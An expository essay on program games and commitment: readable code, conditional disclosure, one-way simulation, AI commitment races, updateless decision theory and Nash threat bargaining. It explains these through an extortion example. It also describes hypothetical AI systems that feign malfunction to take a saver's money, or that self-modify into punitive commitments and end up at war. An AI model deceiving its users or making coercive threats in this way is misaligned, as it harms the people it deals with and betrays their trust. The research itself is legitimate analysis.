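Gauthier's case for translucent people depends on how often they recognise each other. Let *a* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, *b* the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straight one for her own kind and gets exploited, and *r* the share of constrained maximisers. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a constrained maximiser earns 2*ar* − *b*(1 − *r*) on average, and a straight maximiser earns 3*br*. Constraint pays when

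*a*/*b* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

Successful recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than six times as likely if only a tenth is. An agent therefore gains more from being a recognisable cooperator when there are more of them in the population.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument by examining the limits on these probabilities and allowing for accidental exploitation, but still found it defective. The argument arguably shows only what one person should do on entering a population whose members follow simple rules and don't choose strategically. The calculation with Alice's 100 targets has the same limitation, because it holds the numbers of payers and refusers fixed.

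Peter Danielson avoids the question of why anyone should expect a player to act on a visible intention once ignoring it would be better for the player. He treats a disposition as a program that other programs can read and run, so the philosophical question becomes a design question about which program does well against a variety of opponents.

Emotions may commit people to actions and reveal those commitments to others, much as readable source code does for agents. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush can be embarrassing when it reveals a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, people develop tastes that bind them to courses of action they will later find unattractive. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's 1988 book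 on the idea, in which guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Visible anger would protect Bob if Alice could see that he would rather lose $10,000 than give in to her. It would help Alice just as much if Bob could see that his refusal would make her angry enough to press the button.

### How tastes evolve when others can see them

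Economists have since studied these tastes with the indirect evolutionary approach. People in these models choose what they most prefer, but the preferences that spread are those that bring their owners the most material gain. A taste for something unprofitable can spread if it makes others behave better towards whoever has it, which happens most simply when others can see the taste.

Agents don't always have to be recognisable. Huck and Oechssler (1998) proved in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* that a taste for punishing unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game can evolve even when players are anonymous. This requires players to interact in small groups, and it leads to nearly equal splits without anyone caring about fairness for its own sake.

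A variation on Alice's example suggests why the size of the group might matter. Suppose she faces four targets and knows how many of them pay, but not which ones. If two pay, threatening all four earns her $1,000. If one of those two starts refusing, threatening all four would lose her $500, so she stops, and the new refuser saves $1,000 without being recognisable. In a population of thousands, one person's change would almost never determine whether Alice's threats are profitable, and refusing would usually cost that person $10,000.

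Hidden preferences have less effect in large populations. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) showed that when nobody can observe anyone's preferences, evolution can settle only on outcomes that are Nash equilibria in material payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. In Alice and Bob's case, peace and successful extortion are both Nash equilibria, so the result rules out neither.

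Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone is worse off, can become unstable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences. For example, a few newcomers might join a population of defectors and also defect, except when they recognise each other and cooperate. If two newcomers recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred, they each get 2 in that meeting and 0 in the others. They never do worse than the defectors and sometimes do better, so they can spread. Pardo (2017) replies in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable if what players see is almost uninformative, however often they see it.

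Refusers need to be recognised often, because a mistake harms them far more than it harms those newcomers. If Alice threatens everyone she doesn't recognise as a refuser, a refuser loses less on average than a payer only when she recognises him more than nine times in ten.

In most of these models, every agent plays every role. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the approach of Dekel and his colleagues to populations that each have their own role, as threateners and targets might. Targets could then evolve a visible preference for refusing threats while threateners evolved a visible preference for carrying them out, and both would suffer when they met.

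Most of the models also match people at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) calls this approach incomplete unless it includes how preferences affect who meets whom. This matters for recognisable agents because others can seek them out. Frank's blusher benefits from attracting people who need a trustworthy partner, but someone who recognisably pays when threatened is worse off because threateners target him.

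### What else does the code give away?

Alice only needs to know whether Bob will pay, but his code may also show how much he would pay. If his program accepts any demand below $10,000, she can ask for $9,999 instead of $1,000. An honest buyer has the same problem. If the seller had read only that Schelling's buyer valued the house at $20,000, and not that he had made his bet, the price would have been close to $20,000.

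*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses negotiations in which one party has private information and chooses what evidence of it to show. If the other party learned everything, it would offer her terms barely better than walking away. In equilibrium, she can get virtually the same payoffs as if she had committed to a disclosure rule beforehand. But some equilibria leave her worse off than if she had no evidence to show, so being able to prove things about oneself isn't always an advantage.

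Sometimes an agent wants to reveal one fact and can't do so without revealing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would find out which.

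Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 1 thinks country 2 is less than 60% likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.2, which a weak country 2 would accept but a strong one would fight over. Suppose also that attacking country 2's weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.2, while attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.2. Country 1 won't attack as long as it has to guess where the weak point is.

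| When country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **It discloses nothing, and they fight** | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **It lets the inspectors in unconditionally** | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **It lets them in on agreed conditions** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the second case, if country 2 let the inspectors in, country 1 would learn that the army is strong and raise its offer to 0.5, but it would also attack the weak point. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that both would rather avoid. In the third case, country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has committed to offering 0.6 and leaving the weak point alone.

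### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the third case. Each player has a "type", meaning everything that she alone knows, and chooses a device that determines how she acts and to whom she discloses her type. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't pass herself off as another type. The players also share a source of random numbers.

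1. Each device checks whether the others are the agreed ones.
2. If they all are, every device discloses its player's type and plays the agreed action, which may depend on all the types.
3. If one player has submitted a different device, the others tell her nothing, share their types among themselves and punish her.

Keeping the deviator ignorant matters because she might avoid some of the punishment if she knew what the others know.

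The main theorem is another folk theorem. It replaces the security level with a condition called interim individual rationality. For each player *j* there must be some punishment *τ* by the others such that, for every type *t*ⱼ she might have, her agreed payoff satisfies

*x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) ≥ max over *a*ⱼ of E[*u*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ⱼ, *τ*)].

The right-hand side is the most she could expect to get against the punishment without knowing the others' types. The same punishment has to work against all her possible types, because the punishers may not know which one she is. Equilibria can reach exactly the feasible payoffs that meet this condition.

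Without verifiable disclosure, an agreement must also be incentive compatible, which means that no type would gain by claiming to be another. That would rule out the peaceful deal above, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.6 instead of 0.3. The contracts of Peters and Szentes let players disclose their types, but only unconditionally. This lets others exploit a punisher, so these contracts sustain fewer outcomes.

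Simpler kinds of disclosure are sometimes enough. If country 2 had no weak point, it would show its army whenever the army was strong, country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness, and there would be no war. War would also be avoided if country 2 could show its army without showing the weak point. The longer version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an auction in which even being able to disclose only part of one's information achieves less than conditional disclosure. Two firms bid for a good, and both have to pay their bids. In one equilibrium, neither reveals what the good is worth to it, and each bids half the square of that value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner gains 0.48 and the loser is out 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that whichever values the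 good more will win it with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The winner then gains almost 0.8, and the other firm loses nothing.

Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this one covers extortion. Suppose country 1 uses its device to demand that a strong country 2 let the inspectors in and accept a share of 0.4. If country 2's device doesn't comply, country 1 goes to war and also attacks one of the two places at random. That would leave country 2 with 0.5 minus an expected loss of 0.1, or 0.4, the same as it gets by complying. The demand meets the theorem's condition, although country 2 would have got 0.5 if neither side had had such devices. Carrying out the attack would leave country 1 worse off on average, just as pressing the button leaves Alice worse off. Conditional disclosure lets an agent set terms for revealing what it knows, but another agent may set those terms instead.

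### Putting the conditions into programs

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreement, a weakness they share with programs that compare source text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version has one routine for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to disclose, and each routine runs the other players' programs to predict their choices. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates or discloses without first requiring full cooperation from the others. The programs share the random numbers that trigger this, so all the copies stop simulating together. They have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

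A player who submits a different program can gain at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if *e* is 0.01 and 23% if *e* is 0.1. The program also sometimes discloses its player's type to someone who then breaks the agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an occasional undeserved act of cooperation does little harm, and the harm ends with the game, but a country that has disclosed the location of its weak point can't make it secret again.

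A more basic difficulty is that the program is supposed to decide who learns its player's type, but anyone who can read the source code may be able to find the type there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest writing the strategy and the private information as separate modules and disclosing only the strategy. Bob could then show that he refuses to pay without showing what he owns. They also suggest that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside. The copies report only what the devices decide, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to pass on something that another agent's device has refused to disclose.

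DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that human institutions and AI systems fell short of their assumptions about transparency and the ability to make conditional commitments. They believed that neural networks could run a version of their program, but how to build one was still an open question. A network's commitments may be implicit in its many parameters. Two networks trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. An agent that can't check the conditions has no good reason to disclose anything.

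## Who gains when only one side can read the other, or when both hurry to commit?

In the program games so far, each program could read the other. Suppose instead that only one side can read. For Alice and Bob, being the reader is a disadvantage, because the reader adapts to what it finds and the other side's designer can exploit this. If only Alice can read, Bob's designer submits a refusal policy. Alice's program finds that a threat would earn nothing, and Bob keeps his money. If only Bob can read, Alice's designer submits an unconditional threat. Bob's program finds that refusing would cost $10,000, so Bob pays.

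### Paying for a look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) presents a general model of one-way reading. It starts from any game in which two players choose their actions at the same time, and gives one of them, the reader, an extra option. She can run the other player's program, learn which action it is about to take, and play her best reply, but doing so lowers her payoff by *c*. The other player, called the open player, doesn't find out whether she ran it, and his program can't distinguish a test run from the real game. The test run reveals his actual action, even if his program picks it at random.

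If the cost of looking, *c*, is more than the information could ever be worth, the reader never looks and the players play the original game. If *c* is negative, meaning someone pays her to look, she always looks, and the open player in effect moves first. For values of *c* in between, she may look some of the time, but only if the open player is just unpredictable enough that looking is worth exactly *c*.

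### A game in which the reader loses

Kovařík and colleagues' commitment game is the clearest case where reading the other agent hurts the reader. The reader chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Open player chooses L | Open player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Reader chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When she can't look, the open player prefers L whatever she does, because it gives him 1 instead of 0 if she chooses D and 3 instead of 2 if she doesn't. She expects L, so she chooses D. She gets 2 and he gets 1.

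Now suppose that someone subsidises reading, so she always looks. If he chooses L, she replies with D and he gets 1. If he chooses R, she replies with U and he gets 2. He therefore chooses R, and her payoff drops from 2 to 1, not counting the subsidy. He would have liked to commit to R from the start, but that was pointless when she couldn't see it.

The reader can also lose when looking lowers her payoff by *c* and she can choose not to look. If *c* is less than two thirds, there is an equilibrium in which he chooses L with probability *c*/2 and R otherwise, while she looks half the time and otherwise chooses U. If *c* is 0.1, he chooses L 5% of the time, she gets 0.95 on average, and he gets 2. The old outcome, in which she gets 2, is still an equilibrium. If she is sure that he will choose L, she has no reason to look, and if she doesn't look, he has no reason to choose anything else.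 When *c* is 0, this equilibrium fails a standard test of robustness to small mistakes, because she should look if there is any chance that he will make a mistake, and once she always looks, he prefers R.

### Games in which both gain or both lose

Reading is more useful when the reader's problem is a lack of trust. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage her money. If the AI is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split equally. But the company may have instructed it to pretend to malfunction and take the whole $150,000. She expects this, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

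Suppose she can now pay a programmer $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox. She won't always do so, because if she did, the company would always be honest and the test would be a waste of money. In equilibrium, she sometimes skips the test and the company is sometimes dishonest.

- Looking saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have cheated. If it cheats 7% of the time, this is worth $7,000 on average, so she doesn't mind whether she looks or trusts it blindly.
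- An honest AI earns the company $25,000. A cheating one earns it $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she looks. If she looks five times in six, the company doesn't mind which it submits.

On average, she gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. If the price of a test fell to $1,000, she would still look five times in six, but the AI would cheat only 1% of the time and her gain would rise to $23,750. A cheaper test makes the player whose code can be read more honest without changing how often the other player looks. There is also a bad equilibrium in which the company usually cheats and the saver walks away without looking.

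Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar improvement is available in almost every game where both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the open player could bind himself to an action. The result holds if looking reduces the looker's payoff by a small enough amount. It doesn't cover threats, because Alice's ability to bind herself makes Bob worse off.

Reading can also destroy cooperation. Suppose a founder invites a partner to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends the thief to jail, so the partner can safely accept. But if the founder can easily run the partner's decision procedure, she can learn which password he will choose and take his money. He foresees this and declines, so the business never starts, and both would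 prefer that his procedure were too hard to run.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, reading the other player's code can only help the reader. If she has to guess which number he has picked, for example, he can protect himself only by being unpredictable. The open player benefits from being read when it lets him commit to something, and suffers when he needs to keep something secret.

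### Chicken, and threats that the model leaves out

In Chicken, subsidised reading favours the open driver. He drives straight on, and the reader sees this and swerves. Kovařík and colleagues group Chicken with threat games like Alice and Bob's and with the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. They say such games generally have one equilibrium that favours the reader, one that favours the open player, and one in which both choose at random. Subsidised reading leaves only the one that favours the open player. Whether this is bad, neutral or good for the reader depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

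Reading the other player's code can help the reader if the equilibrium in which both players randomize is worse for both than either of the others. This is true in the Battle of the Sexes but not in the usual version of Chicken. Suppose that a driver gets 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −10 in a crash. In the random equilibrium, each drives straight on one time in ten and gets −0.1 on average. A reader who always swerves while the other driver goes straight gets −1. Reading therefore leaves her in the worst of the three equilibria for her, though she might have ended up there without it.

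In the model, a reader who has looked at the other player's code always plays her best reply, which rules out non-credible threats. Alice can't read in Bob's code that he refuses and press the button anyway. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. It is reasonable if only one side can read the other and the reader has no other way to commit herself. Bob can't read Alice's code, so he has no more reason to believe her threat than he had when neither of them could read. But if Alice can place a bet like the one in Schelling's example and show it to Bob, she can both read and commit, and Bob may lose the advantage of being the open player.

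### When the reader sees the odds but not the outcome

A program may base its choice on random numbers that nobody can predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a reader who learns only how likely the program is to take each action. In rock-paper-scissors, learning that the program plays each move a third of the time doesn't help her.

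This change can undo the benefits of reading in the trust game. Their version has slightly different payoffs. In thousands of dollars, honesty gives each side 20, cheating costs the saver 100 and earns the company 100, and looking costs 2. Suppose the company plans to submit an AI that is always honest.

1. If the AI were honest only 99% of the time, the saver would still trust it after looking, because she would still expect a profit. The company earns more this way, so it makes the change.
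2. The company can continue down to 85%, where the saver's expected profit just covers the cost of looking.
3. It has no reason to stop there. Once she has looked, the money she paid for it is gone either way, so she trusts any AI that gives her an expected profit from that point on. The limit is 100/120, or about 83%.
4. At 83%, looking costs her 2 and gains her nothing, so she stops looking. The company then prefers an AI that always cheats, and she walks away.

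The only equilibrium is the one without trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of reading does not help in any game where the player being read sees the reader's move before acting, as the company does when it receives the money.

The saver does better if she can trust the AI partially without its knowing. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, so that honesty gives each side 10 and cheating takes only 25 from her. If the AI is honest less than about 88% of the time, she now prefers partial trust to full trust, and the company earns less. The company therefore lowers the AI's honesty only to about 88%, where full trust still gives her an expected profit of almost 6. In equilibrium, the company usually submits the AI that is honest about 88% of the time and occasionally one that always cheats, while the saver sometimes looks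 and sometimes trusts partially without looking. If looking is cheap enough, both make a profit.

Unpredictable randomness can also protect secrets. If the partner in the startup let his program choose the password at random, the founder could learn that every password is equally likely, but not which one it will be. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, seeing only the odds is better for the players than seeing the action itself.

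An open threatener can lower her commitment as the company does. If Bob reads only the probability that Alice will press the button, just over 10% is enough to make him prefer paying $1,000. If he refuses anyway, she loses about $50 on average instead of $500. Schelling devoted a part of his book to strategies with a random ingredient, including randomised threats. A person has difficulty showing the other side that the odds are real, but a program can have them written in its code.

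### Should the reader refuse to look?

If being able to read the other agent's code puts Bob at a disadvantage, he may do better to give up that ability. Schelling describes a business that passes its debts to a collection agency partly so that it can't hear the debtors' pleas or threats. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong review of his book, gives a personal example. The reviewer kept receiving threats from a former partner and concluded that ignoring them only led to escalation. He blocked her number and email, spent a lot of time away from home, and pretended not to have received any messages that got through. He reports that this worked.

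An agent with open code couldn't do the last of these, because its code would show that it had received the message, but it could show that it doesn't read messages at all. Bob is in the strongest position when Alice can read his code and see that he never reads hers.

The other side's belief is what matters. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) shows this with an example in which two firms choose how much to produce, the first firm before the second. In each pair of payoffs, the first firm's is listed first.

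| | Second firm produces a normal amount | Second firm produces little |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm produces a normal amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **First firm produces a lot** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the second firm can't see the first firm's choice, each produces a normal amount and gets 6. If it can see the choice, and the first firm knows this, the first firm produces a lot. The second firm then does best to produce little, and gets 2.

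Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer then let the first firm be unsure whether the second can see. If the first firm thinks the probability that the second can see is two thirds or less, it produces a normal amount and both still get 6, even when the second firm can see. If it thinks the probability is three quarters or more, it produces a lot, and the second firm gets 2 even when it can't see. So the second firm loses because the first believes it can see, and reading in secret would not have harmed it.

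### When a small cost makes commitment worthless

Even a reader who can't give up reading may have some protection if reading is costly. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies games in which one player moves first and the second must pay a small amount to see the move. Morgan and Várdy (2005) report in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that he found the advantage of committing vanishes in every equilibrium without randomisation, however small the cost.

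In an equilibrium, the second player correctly predicts the first player's strategy. If that strategy is a single action, looking would only confirm what she already knows, so she won't give up any payoff to look. But if she never looks, the first player can't influence her by choosing a different action, so he might as well choose whatever is best against a player who can't see him.

The same reasoning explains why the old outcome of the commitment game is still possible when reading costs something. It also shows how Bob can avoid extortion when he is the reader. Suppose he has to pay $10 to read Alice's code. If he expects her program to back down, he refuses without reading it. Alice then has no reason to write a program that carries out its threat, because doing so would cost her $500 and Bob wouldn't see the program before refusing. His expectation is therefore correct, and he keeps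 his money. But if he expects a real threat and pays Alice without reading her code, she has no reason to write a different program, so extortion is also an equilibrium. If reading were free and Bob always did it, extortion would be the only equilibrium.

The first player can often recover his advantage by being slightly unpredictable, which gives the second player a reason to look despite the cost. The open player in the commitment game does this by choosing L with probability *c*/2. Várdy found that if the cost of looking is low enough, games with a finite number of actions have equilibria with randomisation that restore the value of commitment.

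This doesn't work in every game. Morgan and Várdy consider lobbying contests in which each side decides how much to spend. The first side has a single best amount to spend against any behaviour it expects from the second, so it always chooses that amount. The second side therefore never pays to see what the first spent, and moving first gives no advantage. But in a tournament, the second player sees a result that depends partly on luck, like the length of a rival's long jump. She can't predict the result even if she knows exactly how hard her rival tried, so she is willing to pay a little to see it, and moving first matters again.

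The result about small costs holds only if the reader is completely certain of what she would find. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that this is rare because people are always at least slightly unsure about each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality. In a later paper, Morgan and Várdy (2013) also find that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes. Bob can therefore rely on the cost of reading only if he is very confident that Alice is bluffing. At $10 a look, he should read her code if he thinks the chance that the threat is real is more than about 1 in 900, since looking would save him $9,000 when it is.

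### Racing to commit

When both sides can read each other, each wants the other to adapt to it. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have learned much about each other.

His argument applies to agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation would suffer too much. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

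Which agent commits "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, and has little to do with clock time. An agent that commits before working out what the other will do can't be influenced by it, while an agent that finds out before committing will adapt. A designer can write code that reads the opponent before choosing or code that doesn't, so the problem remains despite the objection that neither program commits first because the code settles everything in advance.

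Chicken shows what happens when both designers have this choice. A program can commit blindly to driving straight on, or it can read the other program first and swerve if it finds such a commitment. Suppose that two programs that both read first agree to swerve. With the payoffs used above, a blind program gets 1 and a reader gets −1 when they meet, two readers get 0 each, and two blind programs crash and get −10 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "commit blindly" in place of "drive straight on" and "read first" in place of "swerve", so being able to read each other hasn't helped the drivers.

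Committing early also means committing with less thought. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later and read each other's commitments, they are locked into a war, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

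Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who foresee this would stop thinking and commit too soon. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each benefits individually from committing a little sooner than the rest. He also answers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. People usually can't bind themselves at will, he says, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't commit to it. He presents the argument as tentative and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

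### Is there really any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 LessWrong post, denies that agents have to rush. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent faces only two deadlines, and neither is urgent. It has to decide before it reads and verifies the other side's commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Bob can think about what to do for as long as he likes, provided he doesn't look at Alice's code until he has finished.

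This works only if Bob can control what he learns. According to the post, the agents who win by committing quickly in these thought experiments are often so simple that one can work out what they are like just by thinking about them. Bob can realise, without opening Alice's file, that somebody could write a three-line program that always threatens and always presses the button. If this makes him willing to pay, he has already adapted to her.

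Kokotajlo has since suggested a cautious first commitment, in which an agent resolves not to think about what hostile agents may have committed to until it has found a good general way of bargaining. If most agents did this before they learned too much about each other, things might turn out well.

### Agents that don't reward early commitment

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that a race to commit can arise only between agents that respond foolishly when someone shows them a commitment. He would reject an unfair demand often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it, and committing to the demand earlier wouldn't change this. He was also suspicious of any theory in which the agent that can compute less does better. One-way reading has this feature, since the player who can't read the other's code benefits from having its own code read.

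Kokotajlo agreed that sensible agents would probably handle such cases well, but pointed out that they are not consequentialists in his narrow sense. He worries that people may build agents that are consequentialists in that sense. If asked today for an account of rational choice, experts would probably give a textbook theory in which an agent should play the best reply to whatever the other side is doing. An agent might also be caught in a race to commit before it could improve how it makes decisions.

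Updateless decision theory is one attempt at a general account of how an agent could read another's code without being controlled by what it finds. An updateless agent works out which policy is best according to its initial beliefs, then follows that policy whatever it learns later. If the policy is to refuse threats, the agent still refuses after finding an unconditional threat in Alice's code. It can therefore read freely, and Alice gains nothing by making sure it reads her commitment.

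The drawback is that the policy can work badly if the starting beliefs are wrong. Suppose Bob initially believes that 5% of threateners are unconditional and the rest are selective. He expects refusing to cost him $500 on average and paying to cost him $1,000, so his policy is to refuse. If the true figure is 20%, refusing costs $2,000 on average, but an updateless Bob still refuses, even when he can see from Alice's code that she will press the button.

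He can allow for errors in his starting beliefs, but only errors he can imagine, and other agents make the world so complicated that he is likely to miss something important. If he learns more before fixing his policy, it will fit the world better, but Alice will have more opportunity to influence it. Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent can keep improving its policy as it thinks longer, as long as it judges policies by the same original standard. This helps with mistakes in reasoning, but not with an original standard that gives too little weight to agents like Alice.

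Two updateless agents can also clash. If Alice started out believing that most targets pay, and Bob that most threateners are selective, she threatens, he refuses, and she presses the button. Each can read the other's code, but neither acts on what it reads. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible, and the race to commit becomes a race to become updateless. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

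Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in principle. He has thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress. He finds it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the races to commit, or that they would combine racing with trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and had only meant to describe what a solution would have to look like.

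Kokotajlo has become somewhat more hopeful. He expects most real agents to start out with learned or inherited defences against exploitation, as people do. Committing early to an aggressive demand benefits an agent only if most of the others will adapt to it. If they resist, the commitment wastes resources, starts fights, and may lead them to join forces against the aggressor.

Another participant objected that the aggressors may not adapt either. They can reason that compromising would lose them bargaining power, which is also the defenders' reason for standing firm. A commitment can be worth making in advance and still be ruinous against a particular opponent. Kokotajlo accepted this. He wrote that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, but other agents may carry out their threats anyway, which would still leave it very unhappy.

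## Why can bargaining fail between agents that read each other fully?

By the folk theorem, Alice could extort any amount up to Bob's $10,000, but the theorem doesn't determine how much he will pay. The mathematician John Nash had offered an answer half a century before Tennenholtz's program games. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. In it, the two sides bind themselves to threats that both can see, then bargain. Nash assumes that they can enforce whatever they agree on.

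### How a threat moves a deal without being carried out

In Nash's model, each party begins by committing to what it will do if they fail to agree. Both then see the threats and make their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for, and if not, both threats take effect. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a survey of the field, Nash's theory selects the agreement that maximises the product

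(*u*₁ − *q*₁)(*u*₂ − *q*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the payoffs if both sides carry out their threats. When the parties can transfer money and value it in proportion to its amount, the product is largest when both gain equally from reaching a deal.

Suppose Bob can pay Alice any part of his $10,000. If Alice makes no threat, neither gains or loses anything if they disagree, and Bob pays nothing. If she commits to pressing the button unless they agree, disagreement costs her $500 and him $10,000. A deal in which Bob pays *x* dollars then leaves Alice *x* + 500 dollars better off than disagreement, and Bob 10,000 − *x* dollars better off. These gains are equal when *x* is 4,750.

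| Alice's threat | If they disagree | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **To press the button** | −500, −10,000 | 4,750, −4,750 |

Alice collects $4,750 for a threat that she never carries out. The payment is half the difference between what the threat would cost Bob and what it would cost her, so a threat improves a party's position whenever it would hurt the other side more than them. If Bob has the counter-button from Baumann's example, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, committing to press it lowers his payment by $500 (assuming he has another $1,000 to lose). Any gain one side makes by choosing a better threat comes at the other's expense, and Nash showed that all equilibria of this contest over threats lead to the same agreement.

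It is less obvious why the parties should settle on equal gains. Once the threats are fixed, any efficient division is an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its demand when the two demands add up to exactly what is available. Nash narrowed down these equilibria by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for another dollar then adds a small risk of losing the deal. The party that gains less from the deal has less to lose, so it asks for more until both gain the same amount. As the uncertainty shrinks, the agreement approaches the one that maximises the product of their gains. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer what they consider a more solid argument for the same solution, based on a suggestion that Nash made but didn't pursue.

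Binmore and his co-authors stress that the theory means little unless the threats are real commitments. Readable code could make them so, which a threatener in Nash's model would want. Nobody is harmed in the model because both sides expect the same division. Two designers who write their programs separately may expect different divisions, so their programs could end up carrying out the threats.

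### Two programs that each insist on $6

Bargaining can fail in a program game because each designer writes both a threat and a demand into a program before seeing the other's program. In Nash's model, the bargainers see each other's threats before they make their demands. Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Each submits a program that accepts no less than $6. Each program reads the other and correctly predicts that the other will never accept less than $6, but it still turns down the remaining $4, so Alice and Bob both get nothing.

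This can happen even when both designers reason sensibly. Insisting on $6 is better on average than settling for $4 if the other side gives way more than two-thirds of the time. If both designers put that chance at 70%, both will insist.

A program can be written to insist on its favourite deal but give way if it reads that the other program never will. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how this flexibility can make matters worse. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting.

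| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

A flexible program for player 2 could choose slot 1 if player 1's code is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. Suppose player 1's designer expects to face either this program or one that always chooses slot 2. "Always slot 1" earns her 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the other. Any other program earns at most 1 against either. She should submit "always slot 1" if she thinks the chance of facing the flexible program is above one in three. Player 2's designer reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", so the two programs choose different slots and fail to meet. Bob's program that paid only unconditional threateners had the same weakness,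 since it gave Alice's designer a reason to write a program that threatens unconditionally.

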